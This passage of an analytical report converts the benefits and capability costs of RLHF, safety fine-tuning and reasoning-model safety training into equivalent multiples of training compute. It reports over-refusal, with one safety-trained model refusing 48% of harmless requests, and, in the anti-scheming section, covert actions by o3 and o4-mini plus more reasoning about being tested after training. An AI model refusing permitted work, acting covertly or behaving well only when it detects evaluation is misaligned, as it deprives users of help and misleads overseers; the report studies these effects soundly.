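- Imitation training improved on the prompted model by more than a further 30-fold increase in size would.
- RLHF improved on imitation training by more than a 130-fold increase in size would.

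The estimate leaves out the gain from the prompt, so its baseline is prompted GPT-3, and multiplies the other two gains: 30 × 130 = 3,900. A footnote to the same passage gives 4 × 130 = 520 and doesn't explain the difference. The 30 is roughly the size ratio between the models with 175 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the 4 may be the ratio between those with 6 billion and 1.3 billion. If the "6B" model is the one that the GPT-3 paper lists at 6.7 billion, the larger product should be about 3,450 (calculated here).

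Multiplying the two lower bounds gives a valid bound if the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT is better than the 175-billion-parameter imitation model, and that imitation model is better than a prompted GPT-3 with 30 times as many parameters. But such a GPT-3 would have more than 5 trillion parameters, and OpenAI never trained it. The factor of 30 comes from a 6-billion-parameter imitation model that beat a prompted 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Multiplying the bounds therefore assumes that imitation training is worth at least as much at 175 billion parameters as at 6 billion. That may be true, but these results can't establish it. The largest model in the experiment is 132 times the size of the smallest, so no direct comparison between them could support a higher bound than that.

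The factor of 130 for RLHF is also less certain than it looks. The calculation requires that the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest imitation model, but in their text Ouyang and colleagues claim only that it beat the largest GPT-3, with or without the prompt.

Davidson and colleagues worry more generally that enhancements overlap, so that their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate multiples. This concern applies less here because the RLHF gain is measured relative to a model that had already had imitation training. They still say they have reasons to doubt the estimate.

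Including the prompt in the chain of comparisons gives a further reason for doubt, because the multiple relative to GPT-3 without a prompt would be above 130 × 30 × 130, or about 500,000 (calculated here). The smallest InstructGPT would then be as good as a GPT-3 without a prompt that had more than 600 trillion parameters. More plausibly, making GPT-3 larger does little to raise this score.

### Truthfulness and summaries

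Davidson and colleagues also report a multiple above 130 on three public benchmarks and little or no improvement on the others, where some scores fell. One of the three is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The other two test how well a model summarizes news articles (CNN/DM) and Reddit posts (TLDR). The table gives the scores Ouyang and colleagues published. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the model's summary.

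| Test | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 1.3B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% | 28.5% | 68.9% |
| TruthfulQA, true | 31.2% | 22.0% | 28.4% | 29.7% | 71.2% |
| News summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.220 |

In the first row, the smallest InstructGPT beats the largest GPT-3 by 3.4 points, and the bound comes from this result. With 817 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points (calculated here, treating the two scores as independent), so chance could account for it. The result also depends on who grades the answers. These scores come from models trained to grade them. When people did the grading, Ouyang and colleagues found that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the model behind the figure of 130, did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. It was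 the only InstructGPT model that did not improve.

The second row shows that the bound can mean little when the baseline doesn't improve with compute. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gives more true answers than the 175-billion-parameter one. Applied mechanically, the bounding rule would give the small model a multiple above 132 relative to its own family, even though it had no alignment training.

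At 175 billion parameters the gain was large, with the share of true and informative answers rising from 25% to 69%, but converting it to compute again gives no useful result. GPT-3 gained only 5.8 points from 132 times more compute, so log-linear interpolation equates a gain of 43.8 points with about 10¹⁶ times the compute (calculated here), which is not a credible estimate. The paper's claim about this benchmark also became more cautious. The first version said InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while the conference version by Ouyang and colleagues says only "more often".

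The smallest InstructGPT wins more clearly on summaries, but the baseline is again flat, since GPT-3's score did not rise between 6 and 175 billion parameters. The summaries may also provide only one result instead of two, because the published rows for news articles and Reddit posts are identical to three decimal places for all twelve models. Someone almost certainly copied one row over the other.

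### What the preference score measures

Davidson and colleagues call the preference metric "overly optimistic" because it is what the reinforcement learning optimised. This is mostly right. RLHF trained InstructGPT to produce outputs that labellers like, and labellers then judged its outputs against those of GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text.

Ouyang and colleagues checked for the narrower forms of this problem. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labellers had. Test prompts written for InstructGPT might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team also used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar. The team told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The models had therefore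 not simply learned the tastes of 40 people. But a preference for InstructGPT's answers is still not evidence that it knows more or reasons better.

The success of prompting is stronger evidence that something other than ability is involved. To find the few-shot prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3, and the team kept the prefix that scored best with the reward model. The prefix adds nothing to what GPT-3 learned in training, yet it improved the preference score more than a 130-fold increase in size did. If each model has a single strength, as players do in the Elo rating system for chess, InstructGPT's win rates of 85% against GPT-3 without the prompt and 71% with it imply that the prompt closed almost half of the gap between them (calculated here). The assumption holds only loosely, since the same arithmetic predicts that InstructGPT would win 87% of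 comparisons with another fine-tuned GPT-3 in the study, but labellers chose it 78% of the time.

That other model was trained on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. It did about as well as prompted GPT-3 and worse than the imitation model, although it was trained on almost 900,000 examples and the imitation model on only about 13,000. The preference score evidently depended more on training with the kind of request that customers make than on the amount of fine-tuning.

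In one example from the paper, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It responded with three more story assignments, also in French, which is a reasonable prediction of how a page of writing exercises continues but useless as an answer. InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers selected the prompt to illustrate the point, but it shows how a model can lose a comparison even though it is able to write. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly says the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts. It argues that fine-tuning had limited scope to teach the model anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

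This also explains why the multiple is so high. Ouyang and colleagues open their paper by saying that making language models bigger does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent. If that is true, the baseline curve for this score is nearly flat.

### The case for counting it anyway

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that customers pay for answers they can use, and that an ability they can't access is worth little to them. Pretrained models are hard to use "because they aren't trying to help you", and standard benchmarks measure this poorly. Leike therefore treats usability as part of performance and concludes that InstructGPT's performance tax was strongly negative for most uses. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and Leike thinks they probably still would if the base models got much more compute for each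 answer.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that investing more in alignment was a better use of money than training larger models, because RLHF did more for helpfulness than a 100-fold increase in model size, at a small fraction of the cost. They limit this conclusion to the tasks their customers brought. Their complaint that public benchmarks mostly test things that are easy to grade is also fair, given that more than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

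OpenAI acted on the result by making InstructGPT the default on its API. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) confirmed that customers on average preferred it, but added that some found its answers significantly less creative, which the company had not noticed from public benchmarks. Labellers' preferences may also miss what customers wanted, since labellers saw only the prompt and had to guess its purpose. Leike also notes that the preference figures leave out any drawbacks of content restrictions, such as refusals of legitimate requests.

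For commercial purposes, the multiple of 132 is a good measure of how many times larger a GPT-3 without alignment training would have to be for labellers to like it as much as the small InstructGPT model. It doesn't show that RLHF gave a small model the knowledge of a large one, and a developer can't treat it as offsetting a loss in translation or reading comprehension.

### What the alignment step cost

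According to Ouyang and colleagues' figures, training the largest InstructGPT took 1.8% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, with 0.13% for imitation training (4.9 petaflop/s-days) and 1.6% for PPO-ptx (60 petaflop/s-days). This total is slightly too high because the 4.9 petaflop/s-days were for the imitation model used as the reference in the comparisons, which trained on the demonstrations 16 times, while PPO-ptx started from a separate model that had trained on them only twice.

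The lower estimate by Davidson and colleagues, 0.31%, is the sum of 0.14% for imitation training and 0.17% for reinforcement learning. The imitation figure is based on 13,000 demonstrations of 2,048 tokens, each seen 16 times, and agrees with OpenAI's figure for that step. The reinforcement learning figure is based on 256,000 answers of the same length, and the discrepancy is entirely in this figure.

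Their count omits the pretraining text, which is a large item. PPO-ptx used eight passages of it for every answer the model generated, or about 4.2 billion tokens if each passage filled the 2,048-token window. The count also omits the compute for generating the answers and for running a fixed copy of the starting model, which PPO uses to keep the new model from drifting too far. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a method for counting these last two items in a related form of reinforcement learning. Each takes one forward pass through the model, a third of the compute of training on the same tokens. The figures below apply this method to InstructGPT and assume that every answer is also full length. All are calculated here except the published total.

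| Part of PPO-ptx at 175B | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training on pretraining text | 51.0 | 1.40% |
| Training on the model's own answers | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| Generating the answers | 2.1 | 0.06% |
| Running the fixed copy | 2.1 | 0.06% |
| Total | 61.6 | 1.69% |
| Published by Ouyang and colleagues | 60 | 1.65% |

The totals agree to within 3%, so the missing pretraining text accounts for nearly all of the gap. The true agreement is slightly less close because real answers were shorter than 2,048 tokens, but that affects only the smaller items. More than four-fifths of the compute for RLHF went into preserving GPT-3's existing capabilities.

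The alignment step takes proportionally more compute for the small model behind the headline result, because the reward model and a second helper model, which predicts the reward during training, have 6 billion parameters whatever the size of the model they train. Including them, the step took just under 3% of the compute used to train the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, which would lower the bound on m from 132 to about 128 (calculated here).

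These figures exclude the experiments that came before the final run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts the compute for developing such a training recipe at 10 to 100 times that of the last few runs. Applied to the 1.8% figure, that would be 18% to 180% of GPT-3's compute. The upper end can't be right for InstructGPT, since Ouyang and colleagues say that all their training runs, experiments included, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. InstructGPT also required human labour, which OpenAI puts at about 20,000 hours of feedback.

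### Later comparisons

It is hard to find a study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the central test, in which people choose between a small aligned model and a much larger base model from the same family. The closest work compares aligned and base models of the same size.

*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared base models given a carefully designed prompt with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Prompting generally fell further behind fine-tuning in small models. This is a reason not to apply InstructGPT's multiple to large models, because the bound of 132 is based entirely on the effect of training on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The gap also varied between model families. The tuned version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was clearly better than its prompted base model, while the difference was fairly small for the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM. The researchers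 suggest that this is because Llama had preference training and EuroLLM did not, though they call for more work to confirm it.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) tested the Qwen2.5 models on pairs of pre-written answers, one labeled as better. It scored each model by how often it gave the better answer the higher probability. Tuned models beat base models at every size, and the tuned models' score rose from 0.63 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.77 at 7 billion. Larger base models also tended to score higher, so a compute multiple based on a measure like this would be easier to interpret than InstructGPT's. But assigning a high probability to a good answer is different from writing one, and people did not choose between the models' own outputs in this test.

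## Benchmark scores lost after preference and safety training

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues tested three sizes of every model, so we can convert most of these losses into multiples of training compute. For the largest InstructGPT, with solved examples in the prompt, the multiples range from about 2.4 on a test of common sense to about 0.09 on translation. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can lose more. In one experiment, ten minutes of safety fine-tuning left a 32-billion-parameter model scoring below a 7-billion-parameter model that hadn't had this training.

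### InstructGPT's regressions

Ouyang and colleagues name four tests on which RLHF made GPT-3 worse:

- HellaSwag asks which of several endings best continues a short description of a scene.
- SQuADv2 asks questions about a passage, and the model has to notice when the passage doesn't contain the answer.
- DROP also uses passages, but the answers take some counting, comparing or arithmetic.
- The translation test consists of 1,500 French sentences to put into English.

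The HellaSwag score is the percentage of correct choices. The two reading tests measure the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, and the translation test measures overlap with a reference translation. In the table, PPO is RLHF alone, and PPO-ptx, which became InstructGPT, is RLHF with pretraining text mixed in. Each cell gives the scores at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
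|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 54.9 / 67.3 / 78.1 | 50.7 / 64.6 / 74.3 | 55.2 / 69.0 / 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 55.0 / 67.7 / 79.1 | 53.0 / 67.1 / 75.9 | 55.9 / 69.4 / 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 52.0 / 58.7 / 64.3 | 45.4 / 47.4 / 43.7 | 45.5 / 47.2 / 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 58.9 / 62.3 / 69.8 | 48.1 / 52.3 / 52.0 | 58.3 / 63.8 / 69.9 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 17.7 / 20.0 / 27.5 | 14.7 / 12.3 / 13.1 | 14.7 / 10.6 / 15.2 |
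| DROP | few-shot | 25.4 / 30.1 / 35.3 | 21.6 / 27.1 / 27.8 | 23.9 / 29.4 / 33.3 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 30.7 / 35.0 / 38.9 | 19.9 / 25.2 / 24.2 | 25.8 / 30.4 / 34.3 |
| French to English | few-shot | 31.4 / 35.5 / 39.9 | 21.7 / 30.0 / 26.6 | 27.7 / 33.6 / 36.8 |

RLHF alone did serious damage to the largest model. The 175-billion-parameter PPO model scored below the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 on translation and, with or without examples in the prompt, on SQuADv2. Mixing in pretraining text (PPO-ptx) recovered much of the loss and raised the HellaSwag score above that of the same-size GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues write that the model still lagged on the other three tests, which is true of its zero-shot scores, but with examples in the prompt it matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2.

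The appendix shows a similar fall on QuAC, a test not on the paper's list, in which a model answers a series of questions about one passage. The largest PPO model's few-shot score dropped from 45.4 to 36.0, and PPO-ptx raised it to 47.0.

### Converting the losses into compute

OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens, so compute is proportional to parameters. For the 175-billion-parameter models, log-linear interpolation then gives:

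m = (6/175)^s

where s is the loss in points divided by the gap between the GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters. A model that loses a quarter of the gap has an m of 0.43. On few-shot translation the gap is 4.44 points, and PPO-ptx lost 3.17 of them, or 71%, so m is about 0.09. If a treated model scores below one of the smaller GPT-3 models, the table gives only a maximum. All the multiples are calculated here.

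| Test | PPO, zero-shot | PPO, few-shot | PPO-ptx, zero-shot | PPO-ptx, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.31 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| SQuADv2 | below 0.008 | below 0.008 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| DROP | below 0.008 | below 0.035 | below 0.008 | 0.29 |
| French to English | below 0.008 | below 0.008 | below 0.035 | 0.09 |

PPO-ptx's zero-shot and few-shot losses differ too much for both to measure lost ability. On DROP, it lost 12.3 points without examples but only 1.9 with them. The pattern is clearer in the model that had only imitation training. At 175 billion parameters, it scored 15.8 zero-shot, far below GPT-3's 27.5, but 35.9 few-shot, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3. Four worked passages in the prompt were enough to restore the score, so the model still had the ability. It had probably learned to answer in a different style, perhaps in full sentences, which lowers its score when the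 correct answer is two or three words. The few-shot results are therefore the better estimate of the ability lost to RLHF, though a customer who never supplies examples would still experience the zero-shot loss.

DROP has 9,536 questions, so chance doesn't explain the few-shot losses on it. But the SQuADv2 multiple of 1.1 comes from a difference of 0.18 points on 11,873 questions, so it is best read as 1. Ouyang and colleagues give no margins of error for translation because their software doesn't report them.

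The multiples are very low partly because of the baseline. As the previous section explained, the largest GPT-3 had too little training text for its size. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a family of models with a better balance of size and training text would have needed only about 10 times the compute, rather than 29, to go from the loss of the 6-billion-parameter model to that of the largest. On that curve, the few-shot multiples rise to about 0.19 for translation and 0.43 for DROP (calculated here). These are still large penalties for drops of 3 and 2 points.

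Some of the other tests have no usable slope. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, GPT-3's few-shot score fell from 68.2% at 6 billion parameters to 61.4% at 175 billion. Because the curve falls, InstructGPT's score of 76.5% can't be converted to a value of m. On SST, which tests whether a model can tell if a snippet of a film review is positive, GPT-3 gained only 1.4 points over the same range. InstructGPT's loss of 0.6 points would convert to an m of 0.24, but a difference that small is well within chance on 872 questions.

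The penalty was also no smaller at 175 billion parameters than at 6 billion. For the 6-billion-parameter model, the same calculation with the next smaller GPT-3 gives 0.49 for few-shot translation and 0.80 for DROP. Anthropic's models showed the opposite trend, with alignment training lowering scores in small models and raising them in large ones. However, part of the difference between the 6- and 175-billion-parameter results comes from the flattening of the GPT-3 curve.

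GPT-4 seems to have avoided such losses, at least on exams. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it. The report gives neither the model's size nor its training compute, so there is no slope for converting the difference into a multiple of compute, but the slope matters less than usual when scores are this close. If 100 times more compute added 10 points, a gain of 0.3 points would mean an m of 1.15, and if it added 5 points, 1.32 (calculated here). Both are close enough to 1 that chance could account for the difference. But an average over multiple-choice questions could miss a loss in translation like InstructGPT's.

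### Why fine-tuning erases abilities

The usual explanation is forgetting. A language model uses the same parameters for translation as for chatting with customers, and fine-tuning adjusts them using only the new task. Whether an old ability suffers depends on the direction of the adjustment. The gradient of a loss gives the amount by which the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and training moves the parameters against it. For one small step of size η on the new task, the effect on the old one is approximately:

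change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_new · g_old)

A training step that improves the new task also lowers the loss on the old task if the two tasks' gradients have a positive dot product, and slightly raises it if the dot product is negative. Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and nothing corrects these increases as they add up.

PPO already contains one safeguard, a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues strengthened this penalty in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at 100 times the normal strength, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply because the model could no longer learn what labellers liked. Measuring the divergence from the original GPT-3 instead of the imitation model made little difference.

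Mixing in pretraining text worked better. This method, PPO-ptx, adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary web text, with an adjustable weight. In the small model, a weight of 20 or more reversed the drops in score on both tests with little reduction in reward, and a weight of 27.8 worked at all three model sizes. With four passages of pretraining text for each answer the model generated, the model's loss on that kind of text often kept rising during training. In preliminary runs with 32 passages, people rated the answers higher, but training took several times longer, so the team used eight.

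The difference probably arises because the two methods constrain the model on different text. The KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, and more than 96% of the training prompts and answers were in English. A model can stay close to its starting point on those and still get worse at reading French. Pretraining text covers French, arithmetic and most other things GPT-3 had learned, so its gradient directly opposes the damage. But this protection is limited. When the team trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

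Scores can also decline for reasons other than forgetting. In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 models on growing amounts of instruction data and found that scores on knowledge and reasoning tests rose at first and then declined. Neither adding an equal amount of pretraining text nor filtering out low-quality examples removed the decline. They suspect the model begins to learn quirks of the data set. Early in training, the loss improved equally on training examples and on examples held back for testing, but by the end it was improving almost 20 times as much on the training examples.

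This is weaker evidence against forgetting than it may seem, because Fu and colleagues measured the decline from a peak during training. The finished 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, up from 46.0% before fine-tuning. Their experiment also involved only imitation training, whereas the worst losses in InstructGPT came with reinforcement learning.

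### Weight averaging

PPO-ptx requires pretraining data, which few companies publish, so ordinary developers often can't use it. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared remedies that don't require this data. They started from OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, taught it to follow instructions, and then repeatedly fine-tuned it on whichever of its own answers a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

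Most of the remedies they tried limit how far the parameters or the outputs can move. These include stopping early, penalising distance from the starting parameters, and LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's parameters. All of them reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the reward. The best trade-off usually came from something simpler, averaging each parameter's value before and after RLHF:

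θ_average = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after

An α of 0 gives the original model, and an α of 1 gives the fully trained one. Lin and colleagues then improved the method by choosing a separate α for each of several groups of layers, and confirmed the benefit on Mistral-7B.

Because OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public, the study could also test replay, the method behind PPO-ptx. Averaging beat replay on two of three groups of tests, even when the study replayed four times as much text as it used for RLHF. That was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, while PPO-ptx replayed up to 1.4% as much text as GPT-3's pretraining used, so the result doesn't show that averaging would have beaten OpenAI's version. The main experiments used a single model size, so we can't convert the losses into multiples of training compute.

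### Gradient projection

More recent methods modify the gradients themselves. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate gradients on a few hundred examples of ordinary helpfulness and truthfulness. They then subtract from each safety update the part along those gradients' directions, so that the dot product in the formula above becomes zero. They recalculate the directions every few steps because the gradients change as the parameters change. The guarantee is approximate and covers only abilities that the chosen examples represent.

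Tests of the method used three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of models. The starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the multiples below cover only the additional safety training, which used 10,000 examples. The conversion to compute multiples assumes that all sizes were pretrained on the same amount of text, and it uses the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models as the baseline. IFEval checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. The scores are for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the multiples were calculated for this report.

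| Test | Before | Imitation training | m | With projection | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.0 | 0.86 | 73.2 | 0.97 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 0.54 | 63.0 | 0.89 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.8 | below 0.43 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

The improvement came with little loss of safety. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the score rose from 45 to 90 with ordinary training and to 87 with projection. The SimpleQA result is the least certain of the three, because the baseline answers only 3% of the questions correctly and a model trained to refuse may simply decline more of them.

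Projection did not help in every case. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. The MMLU score fell by 0.1 points without projection and 0.7 with it, equivalent to training-compute multiples of 0.99 and 0.93. Projection did restore the SimpleQA score, which DPO alone had cut from 3.3 to 1.6.

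The number of benchmark points lost is a poor guide to the equivalent loss of training compute. Ordinary safety training lowered the MMLU score of the 3-billion-parameter model by 2.2 points and that of the 7-billion-parameter model by 1.5. But baseline scores rise more steeply with compute among small models, so m is nearly the same for both, at 0.87 and 0.86 respectively.

The team also tried a form of replay, mixing 10,000 general chat examples into the imitation training. The MMLU score fell further, to 69.9, and training took over four hours, compared with just under three for projection and just under two for safety training alone. The choice of replay data evidently matters, since a modest set of chat answers doesn't replace the breadth of pretraining text.

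### Choosing the preference data

Another approach keeps the training algorithm unchanged and removes the examples most likely to damage the model's capabilities. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) scores each pair of answers on three features. A pair is risky if the original model already strongly prefers one answer, because training then either reinforces what the model knows or has to overturn it. It is also risky if the answers differ greatly in length, or if the wording resembles the general material the model should retain.

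How strongly the original model preferred one answer in a pair predicted forgetting best. The team sorted the pairs into fifths by this measure and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each fifth. The copy trained on the least risky pairs lost an average of 0.08 points across five ability tests. The copy trained on the riskiest pairs lost 3.48 points and also learned less about people's preferences.

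The main results for harmlessness data on the same model are:

| Training data | Average of five ability tests | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.86 | 45.25% |
| All pairs | 71.44 | 53.92% |
| Random 5% | 75.78 | 52.25% |
| Selected 5% | 75.93 | 56.07% |

Training on all the data lowered the score by 5.4 points. Kim and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.9 points by selecting the data carefully, but a random sample of the same size reduced it to 1.1. So nearly all of the improvement comes from training on less data, and the careful selection mostly improves alignment. Qwen2.5-7B followed a similar pattern with smaller losses, falling from 81.5 to 80.0 after training on all the data and to 81.4 after training on the selected pairs. The study tested only one model size per family, so its results can't be used to convert these losses into multiples of training compute.

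### Safety fine-tuning of reasoning models

Developers make a reasoning model by training an existing model further on problems with long worked solutions. This extra stage can undo earlier safety training, so they have to add more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability the added safety training removes. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One of the two data sets they used, DirectRefusal, pairs each question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning written by another model.

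| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Ten minutes of training with DirectRefusal on eight processors almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower than it had before it was trained to reason. Training with SafeChain reduced scores less but left far more harmful answers.

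All the models in this study have 32 billion parameters, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough second point at 7 billion. It reports that s1.1-7B scored 39.9 on GPQA and 81.4 on MATH-500 before safety training. The 32-billion-parameter model with DirectRefusal scores lower on both, so its m is under 7/32, or 0.22. With SafeChain, interpolation gives an m of 0.56 on GPQA and 0.54 on MATH-500. These values of m are calculated here and assume that both sizes of model were pretrained on the same amount of text.

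The testing conditions may have differed. Xie and colleagues stopped each answer at 5,000 tokens, and their reasoning model scored half as high on one broad knowledge test as the ordinary model it was built from, possibly because the limit cut off its answers. If the limit lowered the 7-billion-parameter scores, the true curve is flatter and the SafeChain penalties are larger than these figures. GPQA has only 198 questions, so the standard error of its scores is about 3.5 points.

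These multiples describe how much worse the model became, not how much compute it would take to repair. The Qwen model in the first row of the table had the same pretraining as the others and lacked only the reasoning stage, which takes comparatively little compute. Since DirectRefusal returned the scores to roughly that model's level, it may have stopped the model from reasoning at length without erasing much knowledge. If so, repeating the reasoning stage would repair the model with far less compute than more pretraining.

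Huang and colleagues noticed that another reasoning model lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain. That model and the SafeChain data both came from DeepSeek-R1, so they suggested that safety examples harm reasoning less when they resemble the model's own writing. Xie and colleagues tested this by having s1.1-7B rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it was trained on them. With the original DirectRefusal data, the average over four reasoning tests fell from 57.8 to 18.5. With the rewritten data it fell only to 48.7, and the share of harmful requests handled safely was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Rewriting helped less with STAR-1, a set of examples that reason about written safety policies. The average was 40.7 with the original STAR-1 data and 44.1 with the rewritten data. The mismatch between the safety data and the model's own writing therefore seems to explain much,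 but not all, of the drop in reasoning scores.

### Results across several sizes of reasoning model

The best data for a conversion to training compute come from *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained three sizes of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The method rewards a model for recognising harmful intent in its reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer harmless, making the two consistent, and offering useful advice when it refuses. The safety training also includes practice in mathematics and programming. Like the projection method above, SAVeR² modifies the safety gradient, but only when that gradient conflicts with the one for reasoning.

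They compared it with five alternatives. STAR-1 here means imitation training on the STAR-1 data set. Alpha-Align and TARS are reinforcement learning methods designed for the safety of reasoning models, while PPO and the similar algorithm GRPO used a single reward for safe responses. The ability score is the average of five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The multiples are this report's own calculations and again assume the same amount of pretraining text for each model size.

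| Method | Safety, 14B | Ability, 7B | m, 7B | Ability, 14B | m, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 65.50 | | 73.35 | |
| Alpha-Align | 73.9 | 59.95 | 0.65 | 64.36 | below 0.50 |
| STAR-1 | 87.2 | 61.46 | 0.73 | 68.70 | 0.66 |
| GRPO | 82.1 | 61.75 | 0.74 | 72.49 | 0.93 |
| PPO | 75.9 | 62.10 | 0.77 | 72.21 | 0.90 |
| TARS | 84.4 | 63.49 | 0.85 | 72.58 | 0.93 |
| SAVeR² | 94.3 | 64.82 | 0.95 | 73.84 | 1.04 |

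(The paper prints 65.8 for the safety of the untreated 14-billion-parameter model, but its individual scores average 60.8.)

The safest method in the table also has the smallest penalty, so a developer choosing among these methods would not have to trade safety against capability. Sun, Liu and colleagues overstate the result, however, when they describe the tax as effectively eliminated. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7, equivalent to an m of about 0.70. Their largest model, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU, which cannot be converted to m because there is no smaller untreated model of that design for comparison. Some of the apparent success comes from the practice problems, which the untreated model did not get. When the researchers left these out at 7 billion parameters, the score on MATH-500 fell from 93.1 to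 90.6. Leaving out only the projection had the same effect.

The multiples also leave out the rise in refusals of harmless requests. The untreated 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of harmless requests that look harmful, and the SAVeR² version refused 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered this to 22%. Judging by its safety scores, the model in the table is the one that refused 48%.

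### Anti-scheming training

Safety training for reasoning models has also targeted scheming. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

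These rates don't show what the training did to the models' abilities, so we can't derive a compute multiple from them.

It is also uncertain how much safer the models became. Apollo Research found that o4-mini explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 0.9% of samples before the training and 5.5% after. For o3, the share rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they recognise a test. If so, even a multiple close to 1 would understate the capability lost for a given reduction in scheming outside tests.

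## Helpful-harmless and constitutional training across model sizes

In experiments at the AI company Anthropic, alignment training lowered the benchmark scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. The gain appeared only when the prompt contained no solved examples, which suggests that training helped the large models use abilities they already had. The main results for constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed later, are human ratings. These can also be converted into equivalent amounts of training compute, but the result depends heavily on how well the raters can tell good models apart.

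### The cost of a prompt

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues began with the simplest alignment method, a prompt. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without tuning it to any test.

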